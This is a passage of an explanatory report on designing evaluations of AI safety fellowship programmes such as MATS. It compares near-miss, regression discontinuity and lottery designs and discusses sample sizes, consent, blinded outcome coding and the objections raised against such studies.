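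The gap between the groups combines the effect of an offer with any advantage the first group already had, including whatever led mentors to rank those 120 people higher. The evaluator can limit the comparison to the lowest-ranked offers, or adjust for scores and earlier publications, but cannot adjust for anything a mentor noticed in an interview but didn't record. This bias probably makes the programme look more effective than it is, as does any discouragement that rejection causes.

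### Looking for a jump at the cutoff

A regression discontinuity study needs each applicant's score, admission decision and later outcome. The evaluator plots the share of applicants who later work in AI safety at each score, fits one line below the cutoff and another above it, and measures the gap between the lines at the cutoff. If applicants with 69 and 70 points are similar but only those with 70 get in, the programme is the likely cause of a sudden jump in that share. The result applies only to applicants at the cutoff.

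The estimate will be wrong if the true relationship is a curve and the evaluator fits straight lines, or if staff raise a favourite's score from 69 to 70. The method has a good record when done properly. Marginal Revolution's *Regression Discontinuity Works* (2018) describes a paper comparing it with randomised trials at the same cutoff in 15 studies, where it worked very well.

MATS has no single admission cutoff, because each stream ranks its own applicants. The closest thing to one is the composite score used to decide who reaches the mentors. However, MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* shows that some people got past that stage by other routes, such as a very high coding score. It also shows that streams ranked only 147 of the 791 people (19%) who reached that stage on the empirical track. About two thirds of ranked applicants got offers. Even if 15% of the people just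 above the score cutoff got a place, a 20-point benefit to fellows would produce only a 3-point gap between everyone just above the cutoff and everyone just below it. A randomised trial would need more than 4,000 people per group to detect that gap, and a regression discontinuity would need several times more.

A higher cutoff would not solve the problem, because there is no score at which admission suddenly becomes likely. According to the table in MATS's *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?*, streams ranked 19% of people in the lowest tenth of scores at the mentors' stage, 2% in the fourth tenth and 38% in the highest. (The table contradicts the commentary, which says that almost nobody near the bottom gets ranked.)

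New York's high schools have a similar problem, since many of them rank applicants by their own criteria. *Breaking Ties* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Angrist and colleagues, 2021) solved it by calculating each applicant's chance of a place from the schools they listed and how close they came to each school's cutoff. It then compared applicants with the same chance but different admission results.

Suppose one fellowship applicant is on the borderline for a single stream and has roughly an even chance of a place. Another is on the borderline for two, so their chance of getting into at least one is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5, or about 75%. The evaluator would compare the second applicant only with others who had a 75% chance. This deals with the objection that someone waitlisted by a popular stream may be stronger than someone admitted by another. But the method needs many borderline applicants, and a stream with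 one or two places has very few. MATS would have to combine many streams and cohorts, and would also need to know exactly how it turned the rankings into offers.

### Drawing lots near the line

In a lottery, reviewers first sort the 183 acceptable applicants into those they are sure about and those they can hardly tell apart. Suppose they are sure about 80, who get places automatically. The other 103 enter a draw for the remaining 40 places, and the evaluator follows the 40 winners and 63 losers.

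A lottery among borderline applicants would measure the effect of an offer on that group. Chance decides who wins, so winners and losers differ systematically only in whether they got an offer. The study needs no scores after the draw. It can still go wrong if staff overrule the draw, if losers are harder to trace, or if losing puts people off the field.

Waiting lists create a subtler problem, which *Estimating the effect of treatments allocated by randomized waiting lists* (de Chaisemartin and Behaghel, 2015) illustrates with an example. Five people compete for three places, and one of the five would decline. Offers go out in random order until three people accept. On average, 85% of the people who get an offer would accept, compared with 80% of those who never get one, because the last offer always goes to someone who would accept. The two groups therefore don't match, and people who would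 accept may also be keener. Of 43 published articles on such lotteries, 22 compared these two groups.

The bias is worst on short lists, such as a mentor's. De Chaisemartin and Behaghel correct it by giving slightly less weight to people who accept offers, but their correction requires at least two places per list. For a mentor with one place, comparing people by whether they got a first-round offer is safer but less precise.

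### How many people each design needs

Researchers usually plan a study to have 80% power at 5% significance. As Gan (2025), in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*, explains, this means an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of the expected size, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. To compare two equal groups, where p₁ and p₂ are the shares working in AI safety:

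people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a difference between 80% and 60% requires 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.24) ÷ 0.04, or 79 people per group. Detecting a difference half that size, between 80% and 70%, requires 291 per group, nearly four times as many.

A regression discontinuity needs more people than a randomised trial because admission depends on score, which makes it hard to separate the effect of admission from that of being a stronger applicant. The World Bank's *Power Calculations for Regression Discontinuity Evaluations* gives the multiplier as 1 ÷ (1 − r²), where r is the correlation between score and admission. With half the applicants above the cutoff, the multiplier is 2.75 if scores follow a bell curve and 4 if they are evenly spread. These figures assume that straight lines fit the results of all applicants, and evaluators usually avoid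 relying on that assumption by discarding people far from the cutoff. Using data from four education studies, Deke and Dragoset's *Statistical Power for Regression Discontinuity Designs in Education* (2012) found that after this narrowing the method needed 9 to 17 times as many people or schools as a randomised trial.

| Share in AI safety: admitted, not admitted | Lottery, people per group | Discontinuity, using all scores | Discontinuity, using scores near the cutoff |
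|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, 60% | 79 | 217–316 | 711–1,343 |
| 80%, 70% | 291 | 800–1,164 | 2,619–4,947 |

These multipliers come from research on schools, so they are rough guides for fellowships. NCEE's *Statistical Power for Regression Discontinuity Designs in Education Evaluations* (2008), a report for the US Department of Education, concludes that a discontinuity study typically needs three to four times as many schools as a randomised trial. The report gives a multiplier of 2.5 to 3 when two thirds of the people are above the line, as with 120 offers and a waiting list of 63. If a single score decided admission, the programme would then need about three cohorts to detect a 20-point gap.

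The simple near-miss comparison does better. With 120 people in one group and 63 in the other, one cohort gives about an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 80% and 60%. If the rates are 80% and 70%, that chance falls to about 31%, and the programme would need four cohorts to bring it back to 80%. The lottery for 40 places has about a 62% chance of detecting the difference between 80% and 60% with one cohort and 89% with two.

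A small study that finds no significant difference does not show that the programme has no effect. If one cohort produced a gap of 10 points, the margin of error would be about 13 points either way, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from −3 to 23. That range would still be useful to a donor. At MATS's marginal cost of $40,800 per fellow, a gap of at most 23 points means that each additional researcher near the line costs at least $177,000, which is more than the median of $125,000 that people in the field said they would pay.

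### When near-misses go elsewhere

All these calculations hold only if people who miss out do not get the same help elsewhere. Suppose a fellowship raises someone's chance of working in AI safety from 60% to 80%, but half the applicants who narrowly miss out join an equally good programme. Their average chance rises to 70%, so the study would measure a gap of 10 points instead of the true 20. The evaluator would then need 291 people per group instead of 79.

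Many rejected applicants are likely to join a later round or find support elsewhere. MATS reports that 86 of the people its mentors ranked for summer 2026, nearly half, had applied in an earlier round. Some were presumably near-misses then, and a study covering both rounds would count them as both rejected applicants and fellows. Programmes also have good reasons to help the people they reject. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, a post updated in September 2026, offers template letters that direct them to other opportunities and ways to improve. Evaluators should not discourage such help, but they should record what each person does next.

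If all the admitted applicants and half the rejected ones attended some fellowship, the evaluator can divide the 10-point gap by the 50-point difference in attendance to recover the 20-point effect of attending. This also doubles the margin of error, and the answer is right only if the other programmes are equally good. The 10-point gap is the effect of admission to this particular programme on its applicants. It still understates the programme's benefit to the field, because a narrowly rejected applicant who takes a place elsewhere may keep another person out.

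Pooling data from several programmes would help with both problems. The evaluator would have enough people within a year or two, and could see when someone rejected by MATS was a fellow at Astra or LASR. The evaluator could then compare people who got into at least one programme with similar people who got into none. However, a donor could not use an average across programmes to work out which one works best.

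### Consent, definitions and blind coding

Applicants gave programmes their data to apply for a place, and studying their careers is a different purpose. Thomas-Walters would have each programme either ask past applicants for consent or document why it has a legitimate interest in using the data without asking again. Analysts would work with codes instead of names and report nothing about individuals. For future rounds, she suggests a consent tick-box on the application form. This would also improve the study, because people would decide before they knew whether they had got in. If asked afterwards, happy fellows may agree more often than disappointed applicants.

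The evaluator should publish the definition of success, the follow-up date and the method of analysis before anyone connects the scores to the outcomes. In MATS's follow-up of its spring 2024 extension, the placement rate could range from about 17% to 83% depending only on how a placement was defined. One reader of Thomas-Walters's proposal pointed out that a programme could run the analysis privately and hand over the data only if it liked the result. A public plan makes this harder to do unnoticed, particularly if an outside researcher receives the full list of applicants at the start.

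Whoever decides whether a job counts as AI safety should not know who was admitted. Many profiles mention the fellowship, so one person would have to copy out the employer, job title and start date for another to judge. In medicine, according to *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials*, earlier reviews found that assessors who knew which treatment patients had received could exaggerate its effect by 27% to 68%. *The impact of blinding on trial results* pooled a larger set of studies and found a bias in the same direction, but reported low confidence in most of that evidence. The risk of bias is probably small for a job at a well-known safety organisation, and larger for "independent researcher" or a post at an AI company.

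### Measuring more than jobs

A job count misses the benefit to people who would have entered the field anyway but who start sooner or do better work because of the fellowship. Recording the date of each person's first full-time safety job would capture the speed-up that Kidd emphasises. The evaluator should measure the time to that job from the admission decision, so that it includes the months spent on the fellowship.

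Research quality is harder to measure. Kidd has suggested that a panel of experts could assess fellows' work at the end of the programme, but near-misses would have no such work to submit. It would be fairer to ask both groups for their best research from the 18 months after the decision, remove names and affiliations, and have at least two experts mark each piece independently. People with nothing to submit would have to stay in the comparison with a low mark. Otherwise, a programme that helped weaker researchers finish a first paper could lower its fellows' average mark.

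A study in which experts mark researchers' work might not need many more people than one that counts jobs. Gan calculates that detecting a difference of half a standard deviation takes 64 people per group, while detecting a fifth of a standard deviation takes 394. If half the variation in marks comes from the marker and not the work, the study needs about twice as many people, though averaging the marks of several experts offsets some of that increase. Experts may also recognise a well-known paper or favour subjects that a mentor chose.

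A study could instead pay people in both groups to do the same short task, such as planning an experiment or finding the flaw in a set of results. This would test whether they had learned to make better judgements, regardless of who had supplied their research question. However, both groups would have to cooperate, and applicants who were narrowly rejected may be less willing to do so.

None of these measures shows whether an equally good applicant would otherwise have filled a fellow's job. Thomas-Walters suggests finding out by asking employers, when they hire someone, what they would have done if that person had not applied and who the other finalists were.

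### Objections to such a study

Kidd objects that a lottery would override the choices of mentors, who volunteer their time, and could give the best mentors slightly weaker fellows just when their time matters most. The results would arrive 6 to 18 months later, and he doubts they would change much.

These are serious objections to randomising a whole cohort, but they do not apply to tracing past applicants. As Thomas-Walters replied, that would not require any mentor to take a different fellow or make any cohort worse. It would not always involve a long wait either, since applicants for MATS's winter 2024–25 programme had passed the 18-month mark by mid-2026. However, streams reviewed their own applicants at that time, so there is no common score to adjust for. MATS notes in its unsigned analysis that a proper comparison with earlier cohorts would require marking old CVs against the 2026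 criteria. Language models now do that marking, so it should be fairly cheap.

A lottery could also respect mentors' choices. Each willing mentor could name two applicants they would be equally happy to supervise, and a coin toss would decide between them. About 79 pairs would be enough to detect a 20-point gap. MATS had 100 mentors in summer 2026, so if only a fifth of that number agreed in each round, recruiting enough pairs would take four rounds.

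In the lottery for 40 places, about 24 of the 120 fellows would be people from the waiting list who would not otherwise have got in. The loss to the programme depends on how much better the people they replaced would have been. Mentors' and reviewers' rankings are noisy, so people ranked next to each other differ little, but the lottery covers 103 people, and those ranked highest may be noticeably stronger than those ranked lowest. Including a narrower range of ranks would reduce the loss, but the study would take longer to produce an answer.

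Another objection is that comparing applicants near the admission line doesn't measure the effect on the best fellows. A comparison of ML4Good's 15th and 16th applicants, for example, would never include the three participants its bootcamps are mainly for. Even if such people would enter the field without help, a programme might get them started sooner or lead them to a better research question. Thomas-Walters replied that the people near the line are the ones who matter for many funding decisions. A donor deciding whether to pay for 70 places instead of 60, for instance, needs to know the effect on them. But deciding whether the programme should exist requires knowing the effect on all participants, which none of the three designs can measure.

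Some readers thought it unfair to let chance decide such an important career opportunity, especially if the strongest applicant could lose. Limiting the draw to borderline applicants prevents that. Another reader argued that a lottery may be fairer than pretending a noisy ranking is exact, provided applicants know the rules beforehand, and suggested giving the losers a certificate saying they had reached the draw. Other programmes have randomised when the stakes were higher. Malengo, which helps students move to Germany, has reported early results from a trial with 318 applicants, 157 of them in the treatment group, and a survey response rate of 81% (Malengo 2025).

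### What programmes have announced

No AI safety fellowship appears to have begun any of these three studies by December 2026. ML4Good's plan for a comparison group comes closest. MATS has not said that its new impact analysis will follow up rejected applicants. Coefficient Giving was considering an internal project on clearer standards for how its grantees measure outcomes. Thomas-Walters has offered to help design a study and is looking for employers willing to share hiring data.

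Kairos is building a database, Talent Commons, that could make pooling much easier. It will hold information about programme participants and job applicants, which organisations can search when they have a job or programme place to fill. Kairos is testing it with several organisations in the United States and plans to add many more. Kairos says people will be able to see everything on their profiles, add to it or opt out at any time. It also hopes to build a shared application system for research programmes on top of the database, and a system for tracking programmes' impact.

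To support a near-miss study, Talent Commons would have to keep the original scores and decisions, including those for applicants who never got a place anywhere. People who leave AI safety may be the most likely to opt out, so an evaluator would still need public records to find them. The database could also shrink the gap in outcomes between fellows and near-miss applicants, because employers searching it might hire near-miss applicants they would otherwise have overlooked.
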